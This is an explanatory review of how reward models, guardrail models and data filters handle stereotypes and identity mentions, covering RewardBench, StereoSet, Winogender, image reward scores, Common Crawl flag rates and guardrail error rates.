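A developer who needs a reward model to filter biased text will probably start with a leaderboard. The best-known one is RewardBench, the source of the conversations that Mire and colleagues translated into AAL. A high rank there is good evidence that a model can tell a helpful answer from a poor one, but little evidence about gender stereotypes. The stereotype tests are also flawed, because rewording the prompt can change their results a great deal.

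### What RewardBench measures

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 pairs of a better and a worse answer, so random scores would rank about half of the pairs correctly. The better answer is usually better for a checkable reason, such as a bug in the other answer's code. Nearly half of the pairs (1,431) test math or code, and 814 test general chat.

The remaining 740 items test safety, the part of RewardBench closest to a bias filter's job. Some check that a refusal scores higher than dangerous or offensive text. Others check that a helpful answer scores higher than a needless refusal when a harmless prompt contains an alarming word. None compares a stereotype with its opposite, or two versions of a sentence that differ only in the group they mention, so a model could rank every pair correctly and still score "he" above "she" in every sentence about a surgeon.

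RewardBench 2 has no section on bias either. It does include 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, to check that a model doesn't strongly favor one correct answer over another. Malik and colleagues did not use this format to test for bias, though it would suit sentences that work equally well with "he" or "she".

### Stereotypes as preference pairs

Ghazaryan and Dönmez built a stereotype test for reward models from two older datasets. One of them, StereoSet, gives a short context and three possible next sentences. After "My professor is a Hispanic man", the stereotypical sentence is "He came here illegally", the anti-stereotypical one is "He is a legal citizen", and the unrelated one is "The knee was bruised". They used the context as the prompt and two of the sentences as competing answers, which gave them 2,123 pairs of a stereotypical and an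 anti-stereotypical sentence. Of these, 976 concern race, 827 professions, 242 gender and 78 religion.

Winogender contains sentences about 60 occupations, and each sentence has three versions that differ only in the pronoun. In one example, a technician tells a customer that "he", "she" or "they" could pay with cash. Each comparison, such as "she" against "he", has 240 pairs. Neither sentence in a pair is the right answer, so the test measures whether a reward model tends to favor one pronoun across many pairs.

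To summarize the results, Ghazaryan and Dönmez used directional log-odds. For StereoSet, the formula is:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p_{anti}}{p_{stereo}}$$

Here p_anti is the share of pairs in which the anti-stereotype scores higher, and p_stereo is the share in which the stereotype does. A value of zero means an even split, and a positive value means the model favors the anti-stereotype. The measure depends only on which score is higher, so it can be used to compare models that score on different scales. However, it counts a tiny difference in score as much as a huge one, even though the size matters when the score is used as a training reward.

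An average over several kinds of stereotype can hide bias. In this invented example, a model favors stereotypes about gender and avoids them about race:

| Pairs | Anti-stereotype scores higher | Stereotype scores higher | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 35 | 65 | −0.62 |
| Race | 65 | 35 | +0.62 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 0.00 |

Something very similar happened with real models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied five high-ranking reward models in detail. The next table converts their log-odds into the percentage of pairs in which the anti-stereotype scored higher, so 50% means no lean either way.

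| Reward model | RewardBench score | All pairs | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INF-ORM-70B | 95.0 | 47% | 37% | 39% | 56% | 56% |
| Skywork-8B | 92.8 | 49% | 36% | 42% | 57% | 60% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 90.5 | 46% | 33% | 39% | 54% | 54% |
| InternLM2-7B | 87.6 | 59% | 48% | 52% | 67% | 67% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 83.2 | 45% | 36% | 40% | 50% | 58% |

Skywork-8B scored the stereotype higher in nearly two thirds of the gender pairs, even though its overall log-odds of −0.037 looks almost perfectly neutral. The religion figures are less certain because there are only 78 pairs, and only InternLM2-7B's lean is statistically clear.

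The gender result extends beyond these five models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 models, 16 of them built as reward models. Twelve of those 16 significantly favored gender stereotypes and 12 favored occupational stereotypes, while none significantly favored anti-stereotypes in either category. On race, seven favored the stereotype and seven favored the anti-stereotype.

### What leaderboard rank predicts

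Ghazaryan and Dönmez then checked whether RewardBench scores predict these results. Published scores existed for 24 of the 27 models, of which 13 are dedicated reward models and 11 are language models trained directly on preference pairs, which can also be made to produce a score. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

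| RewardBench score compared with | All 24 models | 13 dedicated reward models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on safety and morality tests | 0.80 | 0.48 (not significant) |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Avoiding stereotypes, all pairs together | 0.14 (not significant) | 0.74 |

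The first row covers tests with labeled right answers, such as choosing a safe reply over an unsafe one. A model's RewardBench rank predicts its results on these tests fairly well, so a very low rank is a good reason to reject a model. But on one test that sorts unsafe replies into five categories of risk, four of the five high-ranking models were least accurate on discrimination, with accuracy ranging from 76% to 86%.

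The dedicated reward models favor gender stereotypes at every rank, while the language models trained directly on preferences tend to rank lower and cluster near zero on gender. Among the dedicated models alone, the correlation is slightly positive and could easily be chance. The evidence therefore doesn't support the conclusion that better reward models are more sexist, despite the overall correlation of −0.37.

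The correlation for race also has limited use. Models built on the same base model tend to have both similar ranks and similar results on race. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models only within the same family, the correlation disappeared. A developer choosing between two reward models built on Llama 3 would therefore learn almost nothing about racial stereotypes from their ranks.

In the last row, rank predicts the combined stereotype score well among dedicated reward models (0.74), because race pairs make up almost half of the data. A developer who saw only that figure could reasonably but wrongly conclude that a top-ranked model is safe to use on text about women.

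### Two gender tests that disagree

Of the five models, ArmoRM-8B leaned most strongly toward gender stereotypes on StereoSet. But it appeared the least biased on Winogender, where it scored the "she" version higher in 51% of pairs. Skywork-8B favored "he" in 73% of Winogender pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B favored "she" in 65%. Across the 16 dedicated reward models, the size of a model's lean on one test did not significantly predict its size on the other (correlation 0.38, p = 0.15).

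The tests partly disagree because StereoSet measures whether a model favors sentences with stereotypical content, while Winogender's main figure measures whether it favors one pronoun overall. A model that scored "he" higher for every male-dominated occupation and "she" higher for every female-dominated one could score exactly zero on Winogender's main figure. It could also get a perfect result on Ghazaryan and Dönmez's count of how many occupations lean each way. So ArmoRM's clean result on these two measures doesn't rule out stereotyped pronoun choices.

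Many of the Winogender differences are also very small. Changing the batch size altered between 2% and 20% of the models' decisions on identical sentences, and ArmoRM was among the least stable. On StereoSet, the same change altered at most 4.3% of decisions. Users should run a paired test more than once before drawing strong conclusions from a small difference.

### Irrelevant answers and reworded prompts

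A reward model might avoid stereotypes because it has learned something about them, or because its scores depend little on the context. To distinguish these explanations, Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared each stereotypical sentence with the unrelated one. Four of the five models scored the stereotypical sentence above the unrelated one, such as "The knee was bruised", in 87% to 95% of pairs. This is reassuring because a useful reward model should score a relevant sentence above an irrelevant one, and a developer could still penalize stereotypes separately.

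InternLM2-7B, which had avoided stereotypes best, scored the irrelevant sentence higher in 56% of pairs. OffsetBias-8B, trained on data meant to remove bias, did so in 69%. Of the high-ranking models, it also had the strongest lean against racial and religious stereotypes. Among the 16 dedicated reward models, those that avoided stereotypes more tended to favor the relevant sentence less (a correlation of 0.63). A developer who chose a filter by its stereotype score alone could choose one that rejects relevant answers.

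But this trade-off may be largely due to the test's format. The original prompt contained only the context sentence, with no instruction. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added a request to continue the text, InternLM2-7B favored the irrelevant sentence in 13% of pairs, down from 56%. Its apparent avoidance of stereotypes also disappeared, as the anti-stereotype scored higher in 45% of pairs, down from 59%. They did not repeat this check on OffsetBias-8B, so its result could have the same cause.

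Rewording the prompt had its largest effect in a test of moral judgment. Each pair contained two nearly identical descriptions, one of an acceptable action and one of an unacceptable action. The prompt asked whether "the following action" was morally acceptable, and the model scored each description as if it were the reply. INF-ORM-70B, the highest-ranking model in the study, scored the acceptable action higher in only 39.4% of pairs. When the prompt instead asked for a description of an acceptable action, the model did so in 99.6% of pairs.

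The poor result therefore reflected an odd conversation more than poor moral judgment. Neither reply made much sense, because a description of an action doesn't answer a yes-or-no question. Publishing the 39.4% alone would have implied that a leading reward model prefers wrongdoing.

Rewording the prompt affected the bias tests less, but it still changed 13% to 23% of the decisions between a stereotype and its opposite, and 9% to 32% of the Winogender decisions. With an instruction to complete the sentence, ArmoRM went from an even split to favoring "he" in 59% of pairs, and Skywork-8B's preference for "he" fell from 73% to 61%. In StereoSet, the preferences on gender, profession and race kept their direction wherever they were clearly different from zero. The gender finding is therefore fairly solid for these models, but the exact percentages depend on the wording. Developers should test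 a filter with the prompt format they will use in deployment.

### Whose preferences a reward model matches

Scoring a stereotype test requires deciding that one answer is better, or that two should score the same. When people disagree, as they do about what is offensive, a reward model may match some groups' judgments better than others'.

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) measured this on PRISM, the preference data that Choi and colleagues used. PRISM contains preferences from more than 1,500 people around the world. For each pair of chatbot answers, the audit checked whether the reward model gave a higher score to the answer the participant preferred. The gap is the difference in agreement between the group the model matched most often and the group it matched least often.

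| Attribute | Gap across nine reward models (percentage points) | Models with p < 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 | 8 |
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 | 4 |

These gaps are not directly comparable, because the difference between the highest and lowest group grows with the number of groups. Suppose a model agrees with everyone 65% of the time, and each group supplies 400 comparisons. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points with three groups and about 7 points with ten. Religion has many groups and some are small, so part of its large gap is probably noise. RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B's gap of 10.1 points on religion, for example, was not significant. The evidence for ethnicity and location is more convincing, although the p-values are probably too low because each participant supplied many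 comparisons.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with answers to American opinion surveys, covering 493 questions and 60 groups of people. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and a softmax turned the scores into percentages to compare with people's actual answers. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. When groups were ordered by how well each model matched them, the order was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The order was most consistent for income (0.91) and much less consistent for ethnicity (0.30).

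Elle also reports how closely each model matched people overall. On PRISM, the match ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for Pythia-7B, where 1 is perfect. These figures are hard to interpret because each model has its own scale. Doubling all of a model's scores would leave its preferences in the same order but make its "opinions" look more one-sided. A model that scored every answer almost equally could match a divided public quite well without having learned anything about it. This could also affect the ranking of groups, since such a model would look closest to whichever group is most evenly divided.

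The same audit found another case of two bias tests giving conflicting results. UltraRM was one of the most accurate models on BBQ, the stereotype questions behind Hall's fairness reward model, but it consistently favored the stereotype on StereoSet. Elle also tried telling the models which group to represent, for example by adding that the user was born female, but this hardly changed how well they matched that group (effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15). A deployer therefore probably can't fix a poor match by adding a line to the prompt. Most of Elle's data come from the third quarter of 2024, and newer models may respond better.

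Retraining worked better but lowered benchmark accuracy. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of different groups, then trained two reward models to score those answers more equally. For a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the average gap in agreement fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but RewardBench accuracy fell from 91.6% to 81.8% on chat and from 92.7% to 87.5% on safety. A developer who chose by leaderboard would therefore reject the version with the smaller gaps. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, since Li and colleagues reported whichever of several settings did best on the test data.

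*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favorable conclusion about leaderboards, that the best reward models are also the fairest. Song and colleagues took 2,000 research abstracts from each of eight disciplines, such as physics and economics, and treated the disciplines as social groups. Eight reward models scored each abstract as an answer to a request to write it. Since experts wrote all the abstracts, Song and colleagues argue that a fair model should give every discipline the same average score. None did, and for each model, the average scores differed significantly in at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines.

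To compare models, the study divided the largest gap between disciplines by the model's average score. The two top-ranked models had the lowest results, 9.8% for ArmoRM-8B and 12.5% for Nemotron-4-340B, while the worst model had 263%. But this measure depends on where a model's scale starts. If two disciplines average 1 and 2, the gap is 67% of the overall average. Adding 10 to every score would cut it to 9%, although the differences between abstracts' scores would stay the same.

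Song and colleagues also report the F-statistic, which compares the differences between disciplines with the variation within them and isn't affected by such shifts. By that measure, ArmoRM-8B still did best (70), but top-ranked Nemotron had the second-largest differences of all eight models (428). The other models' results roughly follow the leaderboard order, so there may be some relationship between the two. But it concerns physicists and economists, and gives little reason to expect a high-ranking model to treat women or Muslims fairly. As with dialect, the differences would matter most to someone who filters data with one fixed threshold.

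### Image reward models

Reward models for images score how good a picture is and how well it fits its prompt. PickScore, HPS and ImageReward learned from people's choices between generated images, while CLIP measures how well an image matches a text. Developers use these scores to clean datasets, pick the best of several images and train image generators. The scores can introduce bias because they affect which pictures of people are kept, even though they aren't sold as bias filters.

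*Bias at the End of the Score* (Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how images change when a system tries to raise their reward model score. An image generator starts from random noise. The method leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the noise in 100 small steps, each meant to produce a higher-scoring image. The paper compared the images generated before and after these adjustments.

In one experiment, the prompts described ordinary scenes, such as a woman or man riding a bike, with no request for unsafe or revealing images. Optimizing for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier labeled sexual or otherwise unsafe for work by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male subjects. Exposed skin also increased 2.3 times as much for female subjects as for male subjects.

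In another experiment, the prompts named only an occupation, such as a doctor, and Magid and colleagues searched for starting noise that produced people of different races. After optimization, a large share of the non-White subjects looked White to the classifier:

| Score being raised | Non-White subjects who became White |
| --- | --- |
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

White subjects overwhelmingly stayed White. Some of the change in non-White subjects could come from the generator, which tends to produce White doctors by default and might drift back toward them whenever the noise changes. To test the role of the score, Magid and colleagues optimized the images to lower it instead. Non-White subjects were then much more likely to keep their appearance, so the direction of the change depended on the score. The race labels are less certain, because another version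 of CLIP assigned them by comparing each image with photographs of people who had stated their race. The effect sizes are for 100 steps of optimization. Picking the best of four images would probably have a much smaller effect, which the experiments did not measure.

Magid and colleagues found similar bias in tests on existing images, using sets of pictures that differed mainly in the subject's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest on average and Asian subjects lowest, even for prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". Scores for men and women tended to follow women's share of each occupation in American labor statistics. Another model, VQAScore, ranked White subjects above Black subjects for positive prompts and below them for negative ones. As with StereoSet, averaging over all the prompts could hide much of that bias.

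Part of the problem comes from how people judge image quality. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), 47 people ranked the images in sets of faces. They tended to rank the faces they found attractive higher, even among real photographs and even when asked to judge image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

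The reward models also favored attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial features one at a time, and attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score for four of the five models (0.49 to 0.68). When they asked the image generator PixArt-α for an unattractive face, a classifier rated the results 0.15 for attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of raising the HPS score, the average was 0.87. Raising the score was supposed to make the images match the prompt better, but it made the faces more attractive when the prompt asked for an unattractive one.

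ImageReward was the exception among the five, with a correlation of only 0.30, perhaps because its annotators judged accuracy and harmlessness instead of personal taste. Yet in experiments by Magid and colleagues, optimizing for ImageReward turned three quarters of non-White subjects White. The direction of gender bias varied between studies. Optimizing for ImageReward turned more than 39% of female subjects in occupation images male, while Mannering and colleagues found that training generators on PickScore or HPS made faces younger and more female.

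Mannering and colleagues removed much of the attractiveness effect by subtracting an amount based on each face's predicted attractiveness. For one version of HPS and one generator, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09. They fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each generator and tested it on another 9,000 from the same generator, so a developer who switches generators would need to fit it again.

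## Guardrails and data filters on sentences that mention gender and origin

Stranisci and colleagues (2026) ran seven tools on sentences that mention a gender or a place of origin. The sentences came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use to build training data, whereas most of the dialect and stereotype tests used text that researchers wrote, translated or generated. Several tools flagged mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans more often than other mentions. Two people reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept most of those the tools flagged. The reviewers' result is more reliable than the gaps between groups, which depend heavily on how the sentences were chosen.

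### Seven tools with different lists of harms

Four of the tools are filters for training data. Hatebase and the Shutterstock list are word lists that flag any sentence containing a listed word. HateBERT is a language model retrained to detect abusive English. The fourth, the toxicity classifier used to clean Dolma, was trained on Jigsaw's comments.

The other three are guardrail models: Meta's Llama Guard, Shanghai AI Lab's MD-Judge, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Developers built them mainly to screen users' messages and chatbots' replies, as *ExpGuard* (2026) describes for Llama Guard 3. The sentences tested here were cut from web pages, so these results may not match how often the guardrails block real chats. Qwen3Guard also has a middle label, "controversial", which it gave to a sentence about how to examine a wart.

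Stranisci and colleagues used word lists to find the identity mentions and grouped places of origin into world regions. This method finds a sentence that calls someone transgender or Honduran, but not one that only gives the person's name.

### How far two filters agree

Comparing two filters calls for Cohen's kappa, the measure that Hall and colleagues used to check GPT-4o-mini's labels:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

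Here p_o is the share of sentences on which the filters agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose two filters each flag 100 of 1,000 sentences, and 40 sentences are flagged by both. The filters agree on those 40 and on the 840 that both pass, so p_o is 88%. p_e is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.33, which is low even though the filters agree on 88% of sentences.

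*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026), an earlier study of Common Crawl, shows the same problem with real filters. It compared Perspective, Dolma's classifier and Profanity Check, an open-source classifier. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, and Profanity Check also flagged 90% of them. But Profanity Check flagged 2,155 sentences in all, and Perspective passed about four fifths of those. When flags are rare, kappa is roughly twice the number of shared flags divided by the two classifiers' total flags, which is about 0.32 here. Lowering Perspective's threshold might remove much of this disagreement. Reconciling Profanity Check with Dolma's classifier would be harder, because each flagged over a thousand sentences that the other passed.

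Stranisci and colleagues likewise found low agreement between tools built on different lists of harms. In an extreme case, the Shutterstock word list flagged 99.3% of sentences that mention Central Americans and the Hatebase word list flagged 0.2%, so their results must differ on at least 99.1% of these sentences. In the earlier study, the most frequent matches on the Shutterstock list were sexual words such as "porn" and "nude". Hatebase's included "slave", but also the harmless phrase "married to". Two developers could both report that they had removed harmful text even though they had removed almost entirely different sentences.

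### Flag rates for each group

The table gives the percentage of sentences that each tool flagged. It omits HateBERT, which flagged less than 1% for every group.

| Group mentioned | Hatebase | Shutterstock list | Dolma's classifier | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cisgender | 5.7 | 48.5 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender | 3.5 | 76.8 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
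| Men | 6.0 | 47.3 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 6.0 | 61.4 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Western Europe | 15.1 | 46.4 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |
| Eastern Asia | 3.0 | 82.2 | 31.0 | 51.8 | 59.9 | 82.7 |
| Central America | 0.2 | 99.3 | 8.1 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |

The Shutterstock list and the three guardrails flagged transgender mentions 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. Hatebase and Dolma's classifier flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of Central American mentions, compared with 26.2% for the other regions combined.

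The evidence is weaker for non-binary people. The paper's appendix describes higher flag rates for them from all three guardrails, but its table lists 18.9% for Llama Guard and 23.8% for MD-Judge, both lower than those tools' rates for men. Only Qwen3Guard has a higher rate for non-binary people than for men.

### Sentences that a filter had already flagged

Stranisci and colleagues computed these percentages on sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so the percentages are far higher than the share of a group's mentions that a tool would flag in a whole web crawl.

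This selection can create a gap where none exists. Suppose a crawl contains 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the Shutterstock list flags 200 in each. Other filters flag another 200 sentences about the first group but only 50 about the second. Among the flagged sentences, the Shutterstock rate is then 50% for the first group and 80% for the second. The second group's rate is 1.6 times as high, about the same ratio as for transgender mentions, although the list removes 2% of the sentences about each group.

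The selection also seems to have been looser than it sounds. The four filters' flag rates for cisgender mentions add up to only 77%, so at least 23% of those sentences have no flag from any filter in the final counts. An earlier pass may have used other filters or settings.

The guardrail rates have a related problem, even if the guardrails weren't used to select the sentences. If the flagged sentences about transgender people are mostly pornography and those about cisgender people are a mix of news and insults, a guardrail that blocks sexual text will flag the first set more often without reacting to the word "transgender".

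The earlier study by Stranisci and Hardmeier offers a better comparison for women because they counted removals among all mentions. They linked names in the text to Wikidata, a public database, to find each person's gender and origin. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonized countries and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions removed.

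| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutterstock list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Profanity Check | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Hatebase | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Most of these filters remove women's names more often than men's, sometimes at several times the rate, but they remove few mentions overall. Women account for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and about 21.2% after filtering with the Shutterstock list, so this filter adds little to an already large imbalance. Pornography explains part of the difference in removal rates, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed.

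Comparable figures for transgender people or Central Americans would require the same count over all mentions, including the sentences that no filter flagged.

### What lies behind the Central American figure

The 95.9% rate does not come from a handful of sentences. Hatebase's rate of 0.2% requires more than 400 sentences, because one sentence in 400 would be 0.25%. If all seven tools processed the same sentences, their rounded percentages are possible only with a total of at least 458.

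The number of websites matters more, and readers can't work it out from the percentages. If 458 sentences came from ten sites that all used the same template, they would be closer to ten observations than to 458. A significance test that treated the sentences as independent would greatly overstate the evidence about Central Americans in general.

The Shutterstock list mostly catches sexual terms, and 99.3% of the sentences contained a listed word, so many of them were probably pornography or advertisements for sex work. Llama Guard may have reacted to that content and not to the nationality. A paired test could separate the two explanations by replacing "Honduran" with "Danish" in the same sentences, much like the templates with identity terms that exposed Perspective's errors. Until someone runs that test, the 95.9% is a good reason to investigate Llama Guard but weak evidence that it penalizes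 Central Americans for their nationality.

### What the two reviewers would keep

The reviewers would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged. Stranisci and colleagues also report that flags were strongly associated with blocklisted words, and that the tools often failed to flag private information and explicit hate speech.

Agreement between the two reviewers was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.46. If each reviewer would keep 90% of the flagged sentences, for example, that kappa would mean they disagreed on about 10% of them. If removal required both votes, 95% of the sentences would stay, and if one vote were enough, 85% would. The conclusion that most flags were unnecessary therefore holds despite the disagreement between these two reviewers.

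It is less certain that other people would agree with the two reviewers. Both were interns, and two people can't represent the range of opinion about what is offensive. By contrast, Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench*, which tests safety judgments in context, has labels from about 21 people for each item. Some of the decisions in the audit are also hard to reconcile. The reviewers marked an advertisement for webcam performers for removal because it treated sex workers as commodities, but chose to keep one for "call girls in Hyderabad" because removing it would make sex workers less visible.

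The retention figures are probably too high because Stranisci and colleagues weighted the 500 sentences towards cases where the tools disagreed, which are likely to be borderline. For example, if the reviewers would keep 95% of the disputed sentences and 50% of those that every tool flagged, and the two kinds were equally common, the true retention rate would be 72.5%. A sample with nine disputed sentences for every undisputed one would instead give 90.5%. The real figure for all flagged text could therefore be well below 88.5%.

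The right decision also depends on how the guardrail is used. A developer might keep an escort advertisement in training data so that a model learns that such text exists, but still want a guardrail to stop a chatbot from writing one. The 91.3% figure is therefore more relevant to cleaning data with guardrails than to screening replies with them.

### Guardrails and general models on the same items

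To count the harmless items a tool flags, evaluators need items that people have labeled harmless. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven existing safety benchmarks into about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and tested six general-purpose language models and four dedicated guardrails on them. The general-purpose models received a short instruction to flag unsafe content, while each guardrail ran in its own format.

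The averages below leave out a moral judgment benchmark because it is outside the guardrails' purpose. The averages for the general models come from Hu's results on the other six benchmarks.

| Model | Kind | False positive rate | Harmful items missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 82% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | General | 40% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B | General | 28% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General | 20% | 9% |
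| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 16% | 23% |
| OLMo-2-7B | General | 11% | 50% |
| Aegis 7B | Guardrail | 19% | 17% |
| WildGuard 7B | Guardrail | 13% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guardrail | 5% | 35% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Guardrail | 4% | 50% |

Meta made Llama Guard 3 by training Llama-3.1-8B further, so those two rows show what the safety training changed. False positives fell from 82% to 5%, and misses rose from 9% to 35%. WildGuard looks like the best compromise among the guardrails, but it and Aegis were tested partly on benchmarks that overlap with their training data.

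If only 3% of items were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about 30% of Llama Guard 3's flags would be correct. Using it would then be better than flagging nothing only if missing a harmful item were more than 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

Some of the difference between the two kinds of model comes from which letters the prompt assigns to the answers. On XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless ones with alarming words, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97% of the harmless prompts. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", the rate fell to 33%. On the moral-judgment benchmark, the same swap raised the share of harmless items that OLMo-2-7B flagged from 3% to 73%.

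Safety-Flag also includes 100 harmless statements about social groups, taken from ToxiGen. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 94% of them and Mistral-7B flagged 61%. Both flagged a sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 1%, but it also missed 72% of the hateful statements. Some models therefore over-flag harmless statements about identity, but Hu gives no results by group, so the figures don't show whether gay people or Muslims are affected more.

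Hu measured calibration by sorting answers into bands of confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The average gap was 8 to 18 points for the guardrails and about 20 points for the general models. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* tested nine guardrails on 12 benchmarks and also found that they tend to be overconfident.

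Temperature scaling, which divides the model's log-odds by a constant, reduced the general models' gaps by a factor of 2.8 to 6. For Gemma-2-9B the constant was 6.2, which turns a confidence of 99.9% into about 75%. This makes the scores easier to interpret but doesn't change any decisions, so it can't fix a model that flags nearly everything. Hu also fitted the constants on data in which half the examples were harmful, so the scaled scores have the same prevalence problem as Perspective's.

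### General models with a written policy

The guardrails' advantage on false positives disappeared when general models received a detailed policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of model on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, many with images. The posts included 1,000 random ones, of which 2.7% were harmful, and 1,000 from verified organizations, all harmless. The policy was about 3,000 words and covered definitions, reasons, detailed rules and exceptions.

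| Model and instructions | Harmful random posts caught | Correct flags on random posts | Organizations' posts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 4, its own categories | 42% | 9% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky policy | 50% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky policy | 83% | 30% | 2% |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky policy | 96% | 7% | 7% |
| Mistral, Bluesky policy | 88% | 22% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.5, Bluesky policy | 67% | 55% | 0% |

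Llama Guard 4 is a safety-trained version of Llama 4 Scout, and Shieldstral is a safety-trained version of Mistral. Both flagged more harmless posts than the general models they came from. When Llama Guard used its own categories, some of its errors probably occurred because Bluesky allows things that Meta's categories prohibit. Giving it Bluesky's policy reduced those errors, but it still did worse than Llama 4 Scout. The percentages in the first column are imprecise because 1,000 random posts contain only about 27 harmful ones.

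This seems to contradict Safety-Flag, where the guardrails had fewer false positives on average. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. When Majumdar and colleagues added the detailed rules to short definitions, general models flagged roughly half as many posts. Hu's general models had no such rules. They were also older and mostly smaller, and the items were mainly prompts and short texts instead of social media posts.

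The policy may have helped the human labelers too. Two of the paper's authors labeled every post with Bluesky's categories, and their kappa was 0.81, compared with 0.46 for the reviewers of the web sentences. But the Bluesky sample also contained many easy cases. When two authors later judged only posts on which two models disagreed, their kappa on which model's decision was better was 0.27.

Safety training can leave a model flexible enough to apply whatever policy the user supplies. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* contrasts this kind of model with "prebaked" guardrails such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), models were given multiple policies at once, and the larger model labeled 46.3% of texts correctly under all of them, compared with 32.5% for the general model it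 was built from. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better, so a written policy is most attractive to users with few labels.

A policy can also address harmless mentions directly. The policy written for Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* exempts any "benign mention" of a sensitive topic, such as in news, fiction or education. A similar exception for mentions of identity might prevent flags like the one on the coming-out sentence. To find out, a developer could run the policy with and without the exception on the same labeled sentences and compare both error rates for each group. OpenAI reports better results on BBQ for its policy-following models, but BBQ doesn't test how evenly they label text about different groups.

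## Fairness corrections moved between US states and hospitals

Hall and colleagues applied their fairness reward model to three new tasks, but used only one dataset for each. Studies of classifiers that predict income or illness test more directly whether fairness carries over to a new setting. Researchers have taken models that treated groups about equally in one state or hospital and measured their errors by group in another. The models often did not treat groups equally in the new setting, and simple algebra shows which changes can cause this.

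### When equalized odds survives a move

Suppose a hospital's model turns a patient's data X into a score f(X) and flags the patient as possibly ill if the score reaches a threshold t. With Y = 1 for ill patients and A for the patient's group, the true positive rate in group a is:

$$\text{TPR}_a = P\big(f(X)\ge t \mid Y=1,\ A=a\big)$$

The false positive rate is the same expression with Y = 0. If the model and threshold stay fixed, these rates can change only if the ill or healthy members of a group start to look different in the data. Equalized odds therefore still holds after a change in prevalence alone, even in a single group, as Asiaee and Aryan prove in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026).

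The share of patients flagged and the precision (the share of flags that are correct) also depend on the prevalence π:

$$\text{flagged}_a=\pi_a\,\text{TPR}_a+(1-\pi_a)\,\text{FPR}_a \qquad\quad \text{precision}_a=\frac{\pi_a\,\text{TPR}_a}{\text{flagged}_a}$$

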